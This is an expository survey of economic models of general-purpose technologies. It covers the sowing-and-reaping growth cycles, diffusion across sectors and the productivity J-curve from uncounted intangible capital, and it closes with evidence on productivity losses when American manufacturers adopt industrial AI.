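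### Sowing and reaping

Helpman and Trajtenberg number the general technologies in order of arrival. Generation $i$ is $\lambda$ times as productive as generation $i-1$, with $\lambda$ greater than 1, but nobody can use it on its own. It needs components, which are inputs that work only with that generation. A factory cannot run on electricity, for example, until someone has designed suitable motors and switches. Output is

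$$Q = \lambda^i D_i, \qquad D_i = \left(\int_0^{n_i} x_i(j)^{\alpha}\, dj\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

where $D_i$ is the bundle of components, $x_i(j)$ is the quantity of component $j$, and $n_i$ is the number of different components that inventors have developed so far. The number $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how easily one component can replace another. If each worker makes one unit of a component, and $X$ workers divide their effort evenly among all the components, this simplifies to

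$$Q = \lambda^i \, n_i^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha} \, X$$

Output per production worker depends on which generation of the technology is in use and how many components it has. A new generation arrives with none, so firms keep using the old one. Meanwhile, inventors switch to developing components for the new generation because the old one will soon be obsolete. During this sowing phase, output falls because fewer workers are producing goods, and they are using the same technology as before.

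Firms switch once the new generation has enough components to match the old one:

$$\lambda \, n_i^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha} = n_{i-1}^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

Because $\lambda$ is greater than 1, this happens while the new generation still has fewer components than the old one. In the reaping phase that follows, inventors keep adding components and each one now raises output. Growth continues until the next generation arrives and the cycle starts again.

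Workers move into research gradually. A new component earns nothing until producers switch to the new technology, so developing one becomes more worthwhile as the switch gets closer. After the switch, a growing number of components compete for the same customers and have less time left before the next generation replaces them. This weakens the incentive to develop more, and workers return to production.

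Real wages stagnate during the sowing phase, while profits fall. Each component has a single maker, which charges more than the cost of the labour. With this markup, the real wage is always the fraction $\alpha$ of output per production worker, and output per production worker doesn't change during the phase even though total output falls. Profits are a fixed share of component sales, so they fall along with output. They also fall as a share of GDP, because research that has not yet earned anything makes up more of GDP. Helpman and Trajtenberg find that output, real wages and profits all rise once firms switch to the new technology. They also extend the model to skilled and unskilled workers, whose wages diverge during the cycle.

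Petsas (2003), in *The dynamic effects of general purpose technologies on Schumpeterian growth*, explains that in this model the real value of the stock market drops sharply when a new generation of technology arrives, before anything has improved, because investors know that the existing components will become worthless. The market stays low for much of the sowing phase, recovers towards the end of it, and rises in the reaping phase.

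### One cycle in numbers

Here is a simplified cycle with made-up numbers. There are 100 workers, $\alpha$ is one half and $\lambda$ is 1.5, so output is the generation's productivity times the number of components times the number of production workers. The old generation has a productivity of 1 and 15 components. Developing a component takes ten worker-years. Ten people do research in the sowing phase and five in the reaping phase. In the full model, investors choose the number of researchers, which changes gradually.

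| | Researchers | Components in use | Output | Real wage | Profits | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before arrival | 5 | 15 (old) | 1,425 | 7.50 | 713 | 1,463 |
| Years 0 to 10 | 10 | 15 (old) | 1,350 | 7.50 | 675 | 1,425 |
| Just after the switch | 5 | 10 (new) | 1,425 | 7.50 | 713 | 1,463 |
| Year 20 | 5 | 15 (new) | 2,138 | 11.25 | 1,069 | 2,194 |

Over the 20 years, output rises by half, or about 2 per cent a year. But for the first ten years it is 5.3 per cent below its starting level, and all the growth comes in the second ten years.

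GDP in the table is output plus the wages of researchers, and it falls by only 2.6 per cent. A worker who leaves production takes away 15 units of output but was paid only 7.5, because of the markup on components. Statisticians then value the same person's research at 7.5. More generally,

$$\text{GDP} = q\,[L - (1-\alpha)R]$$

where $q$ is output per production worker, $L$ is the number of workers and $R$ is the number of researchers. If components sold at close to cost ($\alpha$ near 1), GDP would hardly fall at all. The fall in consumption would still be real, but it would look like an ordinary decision to invest more.

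Petsas points out a further problem, which is that as population grows, the cycles in this model and in Aghion and Howitt's get shorter until they vanish. With 200 workers, 20 of them in research, the ten components would be ready in five years instead of ten. Petsas's own version avoids this by assuming that research becomes harder as the market gets larger. The cycle then stays the same length, and consumption per person falls while the new technology spreads. Keeping the slump therefore requires a substantial assumption, though some economists do think that research gets harder as economies grow.

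### Why the slump might come late

Aghion and Howitt (1998), in *On the Macroeconomic Effects of Major Technological Change*, began with a simpler version of the same cycle, in which each generation needs only one component. Let $\gamma$ be the factor by which a generation raises productivity, $z$ the number of researchers, $\eta z$ the yearly rate at which they find the component, and $\mu$ the yearly rate at which the next generation turns up after that. Average growth is

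$$g = \frac{\ln \gamma}{\dfrac{1}{\eta z} + \dfrac{1}{\mu}}$$

The denominator is the average length of a cycle. If $\gamma$ is 1.5 and each phase lasts ten years on average, growth is 2 per cent a year, as in the example above. Employing more researchers shortens the cycle but leaves fewer people in production. So if two economies differ only in how much research they do, the one that does more has deeper slumps but grows faster in the long run.

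In this version wages rise when the slump begins, because Aghion and Howitt assume diminishing returns, which make each remaining production worker more valuable when others leave for research. Wages stay flat in Helpman and Trajtenberg's version because they assume that each remaining worker produces as much as before.

Aghion and Howitt thought that this kind of model got the timing of the slump wrong and left out part of its cause. In the model, the slump starts as soon as the technology arrives, yet electricity and computers took decades to have a visible effect on the economy. Research and development also takes up only a few per cent of output in a country like the United States, so even a large increase in it could not pull enough people out of production to cause a serious slump.

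Their answer to the timing problem was to split the economy into many sectors, each of which goes through three stages. A sector starts out with the old technology and no idea how to use the new one. It then finds a template, meaning a rough plan on which it can base experiments. Finally an experiment succeeds and the sector switches. Sectors occasionally find a template on their own, but mostly they learn from others. A sector watches $m$ sectors that resemble it and gets a template if at least $k$ of them have succeeded. If a fraction $n_2$ of all sectors has succeeded so far, the chance of this is

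$$\varphi(n_2) = \sum_{j=k}^{m} \binom{m}{j} \, n_2^{\,j} \, (1-n_2)^{m-j}$$

Suppose a sector watches ten others and needs to see at least three succeed with the new technology before trying it. When 5 per cent of sectors have succeeded, the chance of seeing three is about 1 per cent. At 20 per cent it is 32 per cent, and at 50 per cent it is 95 per cent. The technology therefore spreads very slowly, then very fast, and then slowly again when few sectors are left. Griliches found the same S-shape for hybrid corn, where the speed of adoption depended on profit.

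To see what this does to output, suppose that each year a sector without a template also has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding one by itself, and that an experimenting sector has a 30 per cent chance of success. Success raises the sector's output by half. The table starts from an output of 100 and compares experiments that occupy 60 per cent of a sector's workers with experiments that occupy 20 per cent.

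| Year | Sectors experimenting | Sectors that have switched | Output, large experiments | Output, small experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 3% | 101 | 101 |
| 15 | 5% | 8% | 101 | 103 |
| 18 | 15% | 15% | 98 | 104 |
| 21 | 44% | 36% | 92 | 109 |
| 23 | 37% | 63% | 110 | 124 |
| 30 | 3% | 97% | 147 | 148 |

With large experiments, output barely changes for 15 years. It then falls to 92 by year 21, when nearly half of all sectors are experimenting at once, and two years later it is well above its starting point. Aghion and Howitt similarly place the slowdown in the phase when the technology's spread accelerates.

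If experiments are small, output does not slump in the later years, because by the time many sectors are experimenting, enough others have already switched to make up for the lost production. With these numbers, output falls in the later years only if experiments use more than about 30 per cent of a sector's workers, which is far more than firms devote to research. Learning from others can therefore explain why the benefits come late, but not, by itself, why output would fall.

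Aghion and Howitt suggested that growth may slow because a new technology makes some existing capital and skills obsolete. When a sector switches, machines designed for the old technology lose their value even if they have years of use left, and the economy has to spend part of its savings on replacing them. If only skilled workers can experiment with the new technology or operate it, the others have to stay in the shrinking old sectors, and those who lose their jobs may take a while to find new ones. This restriction to skilled workers can also increase wage inequality.

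These costs also peak late. In the example, about half a per cent of sectors switch in year 10, but 14 per cent do so in year 23. An economy can retrain workers and replace machines in a few sectors at a time without much trouble, but doing so in a seventh of all sectors within a year is much harder. The model doesn't show how large these costs are, which has to be estimated from evidence. Part of the lost value of old machines wouldn't appear in GDP, since statisticians calculate GDP before subtracting the wear and obsolescence of capital.

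*Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1996) also lets sectors adopt the technology one after another. Each adoption starts a small cycle with a slow phase and a fast one. Once every sector has adopted the technology, they all start developing components again in what the paper calls a "second wave", and sustained growth follows. The paper's main example is the transistor, which spread from its early users to car makers and then to telephone companies.

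### Learning inside the plant

A transition can also be slow without many people moving into research. In *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy* (2007), Atkeson and Kehoe start from the fact that manufacturing plants get better at using their technology as they age. The technology is built into the plant's design, so an owner who wants to use a new technology has to open a new plant and start learning again. They estimate the speed of learning from data on how American manufacturing plants grow and close as they age.

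Suppose an old plant produces 100 units a year. A plant with the new technology starts at 60 and improves by 9 a year until it reaches 150 after ten years. It overtakes the old plant after about four and a half years but takes nearly nine to make up for the output lost in the meantime. An owner who wants a quicker return will keep the old plant and may even invest more in it. If the old plant had improved less with experience and produced only 70, the new one would overtake it in just over a year and make up the loss in a little over two.

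Atkeson and Kehoe applied their model to the United States after the inventions of 1860 to 1900, which included electric power. Productivity growth took several decades to pick up, and their model reproduces that delay, along with the slow spread of the new technologies and continued investment in the old ones. They concluded that another technological revolution would follow the same pattern only if firms had first built up a lot of knowledge about the old technology. The slow transition to electricity is therefore a poor guide to other cases. Where technology has already been changing fast, plants have had little time to master any one version, so their owners lose less by switching to a new one.

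### How the models compare

In all the models, the costs of a new general technology come before the benefits, but the models differ on when growth slows and which economic measures fall.

| Model | When growth slows | What falls or stagnates | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpman and Trajtenberg, all firms switch together | On arrival | Output and total factor productivity fall; real wages stagnate | More workers moving into research; higher markups |
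| Helpman and Trajtenberg, sector by sector | After a lag, in a series of small cycles | Output and real wages | Several sectors adopting close together |
| Aghion and Howitt, many sectors | Late, as the spread accelerates | Output and real wages | Large experiments; obsolete capital and skills |
| Petsas | While the technology spreads | Consumption per person | Faster spread |
| Atkeson and Kehoe | In the first decades | Productivity growth stays low | More knowledge of the old technology |

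These differences make the theory hard to test. A slump soon after a technology arrives fits the first model and a slump 20 years later fits the third, so a researcher who can choose any start date and any variable will probably find support for one of them. Bekar and colleagues similarly criticize studies that treat a slowdown in a particular statistic as a prediction of the whole theory.

### The assumptions behind the slump

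Bekar and colleagues accept false assumptions in a model as long as its main results would hold without them. They argue that several assumptions in the models of the 1990s fail this test because they are clearly false and the results depend on them.

The most important assumption is that only one general-purpose technology is in use at a time, so the whole economy follows its ups and downs. Suppose that two economies like the one in the first numerical example each have their own general technology and are ten years out of step, so that one is investing in its technology while the other is benefiting from its own. Their combined output grows by about 2.3 per cent a year in the first decade and 1.9 per cent in the second, with a dip of 1 per cent in between. Each economy still has a slump, but their combined output no longer stagnates for ten years. Several general technologies are usually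 in active use at once, so this is a serious objection to any model in which the whole economy has to slow down. Later models without that assumption produce slumps only under some conditions, such as when several technologies arrive together.

The surge in growth expected after the slump is not certain either. In *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general boost to productivity from the spread of electric power.

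Bekar and colleagues also object that in the models, new general technologies arrive from outside the economy, as if nobody had to invent them. This assumption matters less for the slump, because the cycle still occurs in Aghion and Howitt's simple version, where people discover the next general technology through experience with the current one. Schaefer, Schiess and Wehrli (2014), in *Long-Term Growth Driven by a Sequence of General Purpose Technologies*, make arrivals random but more likely when the economy has more applied knowledge. This fits the historical record better, since general technologies have come at shorter and shorter intervals and have depended on earlier ones. Their change affects how often cycles begin, but workers still have to develop components before anyone can use the new technology.

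The models also assume that everyone recognises a general-purpose technology on arrival and can predict its lifetime value, but nobody knew in 1950 what computers would become. If doubts led investors in the first example to pay for seven researchers instead of ten in the sowing phase, output would fall by only 2.1 per cent, but the switch would come after 14 years. Uncertainty would therefore probably make the slump shallower and longer, and harder to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

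Part of the slowdown can come before the new technology arrives if firms have more foresight. In *The Calm Before the Storm?* (2008), Schiess and Wehrli study an economy in which firms know in advance when a general technology will arrive and how powerful it will be. In their model, research on the old technology drops just before the new one appears, because firms don't want to finish inventions that are about to become obsolete.

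Finally, the early models treat all the components of a general technology as substitutes for one another. Bekar and colleagues point out that many are complements, such as the assembly line and the robots later used on it, while others, such as the vacuum cleaner and the washing machine, are largely independent. If components need one another, most of the gain comes with the last few, so one would expect growth to take longer to pick up and then to rise more sharply. If they are independent, each one raises output as soon as it is ready, and there may be no distinct sowing phase.

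These objections apply less to Atkeson and Kehoe's explanation, although they too model a single revolution. A plant owner deciding whether to switch technologies compares one plant with another, and switching carries the cost of learning again however many other general technologies are spreading. Overlapping technologies could hide the resulting delay in national statistics, but each plant would still go through it.

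## Do general technologies keep growth going in the long run?

In economists' models of this question, growth would eventually stop if no new general-purpose technologies arrived, because each one makes a range of specific inventions worthwhile and inventors gradually use up the good ones. It is less clear whether new general technologies are enough to keep growth going. That depends on how well new knowledge builds on old.

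### Searching and refining

In *Long Waves and Short Waves*, Jovanovic and Rob (1990) modelled how inventors weigh the chance of a major discovery against the chance of successfully refining a past one. The balance depends on how much new discoveries cost relative to refinements. Suppose that successive refinements to a discovery are worth 10, 7, 5 and 3, and that spending the same amount on searching for a new discovery yields 4 on average. Inventors will make three refinements and then start searching. If searching becomes cheaper, so that the same spending yields 6 on average, they will start searching after two.

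Aghion and Howitt (1996), in *Research and Development in the Growth Process*, built a similar distinction into a model of the whole economy. Research produces fundamental knowledge, which opens up a line of possible products but may be useless by itself. Development produces secondary knowledge, meaning a workable plan for one product on the line. A product line is narrower than a general-purpose technology, but it creates opportunities for specific inventions in the same way. Both activities also add to the general knowledge that everyone shares, which makes later product lines better. If $R$ of the economy's $H$ skilled workers do research and the rest do development, long-run growth is

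$$g = \beta a R + (1-\beta)\, b\, R^{\nu} (H-R)^{1-\nu}$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of fundamental knowledge in general knowledge, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend mainly on how productive the two activities are. The number $\nu$, between 0 and 1, measures crowding, which means that each developer finds fewer new products as more developers work on a line.

Growth is zero if nobody does research, because developers then have no new lines to move to. This holds even if $\beta$ is zero, meaning that general knowledge comes only from development. With $\beta$ at zero, $\nu$ at one half and 100 skilled workers, growth is fastest when 50 of them do research. It falls to 60 per cent of that rate with ten researchers and to 20 per cent with one.

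In Aghion and Howitt's model, the market produces too little research. A small subsidy that moved people from development into research would raise growth, but a general innovation subsidy could lower it if most of the money went to development. Growth also rises when developers leave old product lines sooner, which they do when new products are close substitutes for the old ones. Competition may therefore raise growth. These results concern only the mix of research and development, because the model fixes the total number of people doing either.

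### Several technologies at once

*Sustained endogenous growth driven by structured and evolving general purpose technologies* (Carlaw and Lipsey, 2011) presents a model with several general technologies in use at the same time, which is closer to the historical record. Some of these technologies compete. In the early 1900s, some textile factories were switching to electricity while most ran on steam and quite a few still used water wheels. Other technologies help each other, as electricity made lasers possible. The model therefore groups general technologies into classes, such as power sources or transport equipment, so that they compete within a class and work together across classes.

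The model economy has three sectors. Pure research, which the government pays for, builds up knowledge and occasionally produces a new general technology. Applied research turns general technologies into practical knowledge, and the production sector uses that knowledge to make consumer goods. Some applied knowledge, 5 per cent in the simulations, goes back into pure research instead.

The simulations have three classes of technology. An applied research facility uses one technology from each, and its yearly output of knowledge is

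$$a = \left[(\nu_1 G_1)(\nu_2 G_2)(\nu_3 G_3)\right]^{1/3} r^{0.3}$$

where $G_i$ is the efficiency of the technology from class $i$, $r$ is the labour and land the facility uses, and $\nu_i$ (unrelated to the $\nu$ above) adjusts for how well that technology works in this facility alongside the other two. Doubling the efficiency of one technology raises the facility's output by 26 per cent.

In Carlaw and Lipsey's model, each facility compares a new general technology with the one it uses and switches if the new one is currently better. A technology that no facility adopts goes back to the laboratory for more work. The facility can predict how good the new technology is by itself but has to guess how well it will work with other technologies, and the guess may be wrong. Firms don't even know the odds of different outcomes, so they maximise this year's profit. Giving them one or two years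 of foresight made a negligible difference to output.

They chose settings that give average growth of 1.5 to 2 per cent a year. A new technology arrives in each class about every 35 years, though at irregular intervals, and takes more than a century to reach 90 per cent of its potential.

### When new technologies stop arriving

Carlaw and Lipsey ran the model three times with the same random events but different uses of the government's research money. Output at first grew fastest when all the money went to applied research. After about 50 years, that economy fell behind one that split the money evenly between pure and applied research. Growth in the all-applied economy eventually reached zero, so in the very long run it did worse even than an economy that spent all the money on pure research. Long-run growth therefore depended on new general technologies, although the best share for applied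 research was still around 80 per cent.

Bekar and colleagues also report the converse. If simulated growth has died out and new general technologies start arriving again, growth resumes and continues indefinitely.

A simpler example with made-up numbers shows why growth fades. Suppose that applied research adds 1 unit a year to the stock of applied knowledge, that the stock loses 2.5 per cent of its value each year, and that output is proportional to the stock. The stock settles at 40 units, where additions equal losses. A new general technology then doubles what applied research adds each year. Output grows by 2.5 per cent in the first year, but growth falls to 1.1 per cent after 20 years, 0.4 per cent after 50 and 0.1 per cent after 100, as the stock approaches 80 units. If another general technology doubles the additions again in year 100, growth rises to 2.7 per cent.

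This result depends on the assumption, in the equation for $a$, that applied research becomes more productive only when general technologies improve. In the model, applied researchers cannot build directly on earlier applied research, though engineers surely do so to some extent. If they could do so without limit, growth might continue without any new general technology. So the simulations mostly show what follows if the opportunities run out, and evidence that they actually do has to come from history.

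The resumption of growth also depends on the assumption that doubling applied knowledge doubles the output of pure research. New general technologies can then keep bringing improvements of the same proportional size. If the output of pure research less than doubled, each new general technology would tend to be a smaller proportional improvement than the last. With a fixed supply of labour, growth would then fade even though new technologies kept arriving.

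Growth does fade in *How to Sow and Reap as You Go*, a 2003 paper by van Zon, Fortune and Kronenberg, though for a different reason. Its model was the first with several general technologies in use at once, and it also allowed a potential general technology to fail for lack of supporting components. But Carlaw and Lipsey point out that its general technologies never compete with each other or go out of use. Each one joins a growing collection that produces a single final good, with diminishing returns to the collection as a whole. The eleventh technology therefore matters much less than the second, and growth tends to zero. Steam power, by contrast, replaced most water wheels. The choice between the two models therefore depends on whether a new general technology builds on the knowledge behind earlier ones or is only added to the collection.

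### Renewal without a surge

In Carlaw and Lipsey's simulations, the arrival of a general technology usually has no visible effect on total output. Growth jumps when a facility adopts the technology, which may be long after it arrives, but sometimes drops instead because the new technology works badly with others the facility uses. These effects tend to cancel out, as in the earlier example of two economies out of step. Bekar and colleagues add that a single technology may still affect total output if it is unusually powerful, as electricity probably was.

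General technologies can keep growth going without ever speeding it up. Suppose that existing technologies would give growth of 2 per cent a year in this decade, 1 per cent in the next and 0.5 per cent in the one after. A new general technology adds nothing in the first decade, 1 percentage point a year in the second and 1.5 points in the third. Growth is then 2 per cent a year throughout, so the statistics show no sign of the technology's arrival. Yet after 30 years output is 28 per cent higher than it would have been without the technology.

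Bekar and colleagues make a similar argument about capital. If firms keep adding machines while technology doesn't change, each machine adds less output than the one before. New technology raises the output an extra machine adds, but firms respond by buying more machines, which lowers it again. The return on capital can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on which of these happens faster. In each case, productivity is higher than it would have been with the same machines and no new technology.

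This makes Ristuccia and Solomou's finding of no general productivity boost from electric power weaker evidence against the theory. It also makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can observe how the economy would have grown without electricity.

### How a technology becomes general

In the models so far, a laboratory discovers a general technology or one just appears. But many general technologies began with a narrow use. Steam engines first pumped water out of mines, and early electronic computers did specialised calculations. Bekar and colleagues describe models by Cantner and Vannuccini and by Korzinov and Savin that begin to account for this. In these models, nobody can tell beforehand which technology will become general. One sector produces candidates and another develops uses for them, and a technology becomes general only if the two sectors' work fits together well enough.

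Many candidate technologies never become general. Bekar and colleagues give the example of hydrogen fuel cells, which have many of the right characteristics but which engineers had not made efficient enough for wide use. This suggests a problem with assuming that governments can commission general technologies from laboratories. Work on specific uses uses up the opportunities a general technology creates, but it also helps determine which technologies become general.

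Existing general technologies can hinder new ones. *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks* (Bresnahan and Yin, 2010) examines how this happened in computing. IBM's mainframes became the standard for automating office work in large organisations. Because IBM and its customers all invested in the same system, each improvement helped many users. But this shared investment later made it very hard for anyone to sell those customers a different system. IBM had little reason to risk a new direction, and progress slowed.

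Rivals got around the problem by selling minicomputers and workstations to customers whom mainframes did not suit. Those sales paid for further improvement. Eventually these machines were good enough to compete for IBM's original customers, and growth picked up again. This can only happen if some customers have quite different needs and are willing to spend enough to support a separate technology. Bresnahan and Yin thought a similar sequence was under way in personal computing, where Microsoft's Windows dominated office use and newer products were emerging for consumers. That sequence was incomplete in 2010, so their argument relies mainly on the IBM example.

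In this account, the slow period comes after the general technology has delivered large gains, whereas in the models of the 1990s it comes before them. An economist looking only at productivity statistics could easily mistake one kind of slow period for the other.

### Why rapid progress may add little

Computers improved enormously, yet investment in them made only a modest contribution to American productivity growth in the 1990s. One explanation is that most work includes some tasks that computers don't do. Suppose a job consists of an hour of calculation and an hour of judgement. A computer that calculates ten times faster cuts the total from 2 hours to 1.1, so output per hour rises by 82 per cent. Another tenfold improvement raises it by only 9 per cent, and one more by 0.9 per cent. After that, making the computer faster would add almost nothing, but having it do half of the remaining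 work would almost double output.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the slow tasks "weak links". They split production in key American sectors into tasks and attributed most past growth in total factor productivity to better machines. In their preliminary estimates, the productivity of capital grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than that of labour and all other sources combined. Automation helped mainly by moving work to inputs that were improving quickly. If this is right, a general technology can keep improving indefinitely yet contribute less and less to growth, unless people keep inventing new uses for it.

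### Why early growth died out

General technologies, broadly defined, arrived long before growth became continuous. The printing press and the three-masted sailing ship both date from the fifteenth century, yet income per person in England did not grow persistently between 1300 and 1680. Italy, Holland and Sweden each had a period of growth before 1800, but none of these periods lasted.

Mokyr's explanation earned him a share of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, alongside Aghion and Howitt. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025) summarises it. Mokyr distinguishes macro inventions, which are radical breakthroughs, from micro inventions, which are small improvements to existing techniques. A macro invention need not be a general-purpose technology, because it can cause great change without having a wide range of uses. Before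 the Industrial Revolution, macro inventions such as the windmill and the mechanical clock appeared sporadically, and the micro inventions that followed soon ran into diminishing returns.

Mokyr's explanation is that people knew how to do things but not why their methods worked. They made iron without metallurgy and farmed without soil science. Investors therefore had no good way to tell a promising idea from a hopeless one, such as a perpetual motion machine. The Enlightenment brought the two kinds of knowledge together. Scholars surveyed craftsmen's methods and tried to explain them, while craftsmen gained access to what scholars knew. Better explanations led to better techniques, which gave scientists new instruments and new puzzles. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests that artificial intelligence could strengthen this exchange.

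Knowledge alone was not enough. France was at the centre of the Enlightenment, but Britain had more skilled mechanics who could turn a design into a working machine. Societies also had to tolerate inventions that threatened established businesses. In Danzig in 1579, the city council reportedly had the inventor of a ribbon loom secretly drowned. Britain's Parliament represented only the top of society, but it gave competing interests a place to bargain.

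Many historians objected that few early inventions of the Industrial Revolution came directly from science. Mokyr answers that the crucial question is why growth did not fade after the first decades, as it always had before. He places the decisive change in the early nineteenth century, and by about 1870 science influenced almost every branch of industry. He relies largely on case studies and comparisons between societies, although later statistical studies support parts of his argument. Because there was only one original Industrial Revolution, it is hard to say how much each condition mattered.

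Mokyr's account supports Carlaw and Lipsey's assumption that specific inventions run into diminishing returns without new fundamental ideas. But their model takes the feedback from applied knowledge to pure research as given. For most of history that feedback was too weak to sustain growth, and it can weaken again. China led Europe in technology until the fourteenth century, but innovation then gradually slowed under a court that controlled it closely. Mokyr argues that resistance to new technology explains why no country has stayed at the forefront of invention for long.

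## Do the statistics miss part of the gains?

A general-purpose technology can raise productivity without the official figures showing it, because national accounts leave out some of what firms make and some of what they use. A firm that brings in new computers usually also has to retrain its staff and redesign its procedures. The changes that users must devise to benefit from a general technology are called co-invention. They leave the firm with intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form, such as software, training and redesigned work processes. Statisticians count software as investment but treat most spending on retraining and redesign as a running cost.

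Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, modelled how this omission affects measured productivity and found that the official figures are first too low and later too high. The initial fall in measured productivity comes from failing to count part of what the firm produces, whereas in Helpman and Trajtenberg's model of sowing and reaping, output of goods actually falls.

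### One firm, two periods

Suppose a firm turns 100 units of input into 100 units of output, so its productivity is 1.00. It then moves 10 units of input from making goods to retraining and redesign, which build an asset worth 10. True output is still 100, with 90 in goods and 10 in the new asset. Statisticians count only the goods as output but count all the input, so measured productivity falls to 0.90.

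In the next period everyone goes back to making goods, and the asset adds 5 units, so output is 105. The asset's services are an input, just as a machine's would be, so true input is also 105 and true productivity is still 1.00. Statisticians don't know about the asset, so they divide 105 by 100 and get a measured productivity of 1.05.

Measured productivity has fallen by 10 per cent and then risen by almost 17 per cent, while true productivity hasn't changed. This dip and later rise give the productivity J-curve its name. The extra 5 units and the rise in output per hour are real, but they come from the firm's earlier investment, so it is a mistake to credit them to better technology.

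For a whole economy, the error depends on how fast uncounted investment is growing. Basu and Fernald, in *Information and Communications Technology as a General Purpose Technology*, first published in 2007, derive a relationship that simplifies to

$$g_{\text{measured}} \approx g_{\text{true}} + s_N \, g_N - s_I \, g_I$$

The first two terms are measured and true growth in total factor productivity. $N$ is the stock of uncounted capital, and $I$ is the yearly investment in it. The weight $s_N$ is the stock's contribution to production, and $s_I$ is the amount firms invest in it, both relative to measured output.

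Suppose the weights are 6 per cent for the stock and 5 per cent for investment. If investment is growing by 20 per cent a year and the stock by 5 per cent, measured productivity growth is 0.7 percentage points too low. If investment then levels off while the stock is still growing by 8 per cent, measured growth is about 0.5 points too high. If both grow by 3 per cent, the error almost disappears. Measured productivity growth can therefore be about right even in an economy with a great deal of uncounted investment, as long as that investment isn't speeding up or slowing down.

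### Estimating intangible capital from share prices

Since nobody records this investment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from firms' stock-market values. The idea is that investors pay for everything that makes a firm productive, whether or not it appears in the accounts. A firm's market value is then

$$V = \sum_j \lambda_j K_j$$

where $K_j$ is the recorded value of each type of asset and $\lambda_j$ is the market value that goes with one more dollar of it. Suppose two firms are alike except that one has \$10 million more software, and investors value that firm at \$40 million more. Then $\lambda$ for software is 4. The method attributes the other \$30 million to the training and redesign that accompanied the software. Applied to national figures, each dollar of investment in software would bring three dollars of uncounted investment with it.

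Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at research spending, computer hardware and software, and found the largest effect for software and a smaller one for hardware. Research spending made little difference, as the growth equation implies for investment that has grown fairly steadily. After adjusting for the intangible capital tied to hardware and software, they estimated that the level of total factor productivity was 15.9 per cent above the official measure by the end of 2017, a gap that had built up over many years. In the working-paper version, the gap was 11.3 per cent at the end of 2004.

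The main weakness is that the extra \$30 million could be something other than intangible capital. Investors may expect monopoly profits, which raise the firm's value even though nobody gave up any output to create them. Share prices may be in a bubble. Well-run firms may buy more software and also be worth more for other reasons. All of these would make the estimate too high. If monopoly profits accounted for half of the \$30 million, uncounted investment would be half as large, and the correction to productivity would be roughly halved too. Averaging over many years reduces the effect of bubbles, but not necessarily that of monopoly profits, which can last for decades.

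### Industries that invested earlier

Basu and Fernald tested a similar idea without using share prices. They studied 40 American industries from 1987 to 2004, a period that includes the productivity revival of the late 1990s. Standard growth accounting implies that cheaper computers raise labour productivity wherever firms buy them, but raise total factor productivity only in the industries that make them. The figures don't fit this very well:

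| Yearly growth in total factor productivity | 1987–1995 | 1995–2000 | 2000–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industries producing computing and communications equipment | 6.8% | 14.9% | 9.4% |
| All other industries | 0.7% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

The other industries made up about 96 per cent of the private economy outside farming, so most of the pickup after 2000 happened in industries that used computers.

Basu and Fernald suggest that these users had spent the 1990s building up uncounted capital. They use investment in computing as a stand-in for it, since firms that buy a lot of computers probably also do a lot of reorganising. Measured productivity should then grow faster in industries whose computing capital grew quickly in the past, because they are now benefiting from the earlier reorganising. It should grow more slowly in industries whose computing capital is growing quickly now, because they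 are diverting people to reorganise. Both effects should be larger where computing makes up more of an industry's costs.

They found both patterns. Productivity growth sped up more in the 2000s in industries where computing capital had grown rapidly from 1987 to 2000. Among industries with similar past investment, those that were adding computing capital faster in the 2000s had slower productivity growth. The second result is more informative, because if computers simply made their users more productive right away, those industries would have had faster productivity growth.

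The results have other possible explanations, though. Firms may have copied good ideas from one another, and these spillovers would also produce a delayed gain. Investment in computing wasn't random, so something else about the industries that invested heavily could explain their later growth. Basu and Fernald also acknowledge that the theory gives little indication of how long the delay should be, and it could be a year or a decade. Without outside evidence such as share prices, researchers can make uncounted capital almost as important as they like by assuming that firms produce enough of it.

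### Artificial intelligence in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for the same pattern in individual businesses. They worked with the US Census Bureau to ask manufacturers about their use of artificial intelligence, such as cameras that check products for defects and software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance. The data predate the spread of chatbots. One dataset covers about 28,500 plants in 2021, and the other follows about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017 and tracks their growth to 2021.

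McElheran and colleagues combined the survey answers into an index of AI use. Among plants similar in characteristics such as size, management and other digital technology, those one standard deviation higher on the index had 1.3 per cent lower total factor productivity. In the other dataset, firms that took up AI between 2012 and 2017 saw productivity fall by about 2 per cent for each standard deviation of AI use.

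*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier productivity did not predict AI use, which makes it less likely that struggling plants were the ones that turned to AI. To get closer to cause and effect, the 2025 study used managers' answers to a question about obstacles to adoption. Plants whose managers did not name a lack of AI expertise used more AI. If that answer is related to productivity only through AI use, researchers can use it to isolate AI's effect.

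This method gives a much larger loss of 44 per cent. The figure applies to plants where expertise decided whether they used AI, which were about 3 per cent of the sample and less digitised than most. Its standard error implies a range of roughly 13 to 65 per cent. Managers who see no lack of expertise may also be overconfident, and overconfident managers could run less productive plants with or without AI. McElheran and colleagues checked two groups in which managers' answers about expertise did not predict AI use: workshops that make small custom batches, and firms with a single plant. The answers did not predict productivity in either group, which is some evidence against the overconfidence explanation.

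The later gains are smaller and less certain. For each standard deviation of AI use in 2017, employment grew by an extra 0.8 per cent by 2021, sales by 0.5 per cent and labour productivity by 0.3 per cent. The average early user had therefore grown faster but probably had not regained the 2 per cent of productivity it lost earlier, although the two productivity measures differ slightly. Younger firms did better: the estimates imply a gain in labour productivity of about 1.1 per cent for a five-year-old firm, against 0.3 per cent for a 25-year-old one. These figures cover only firms that survived to 2021, and McElheran and colleagues warn that they are probably too favourable.

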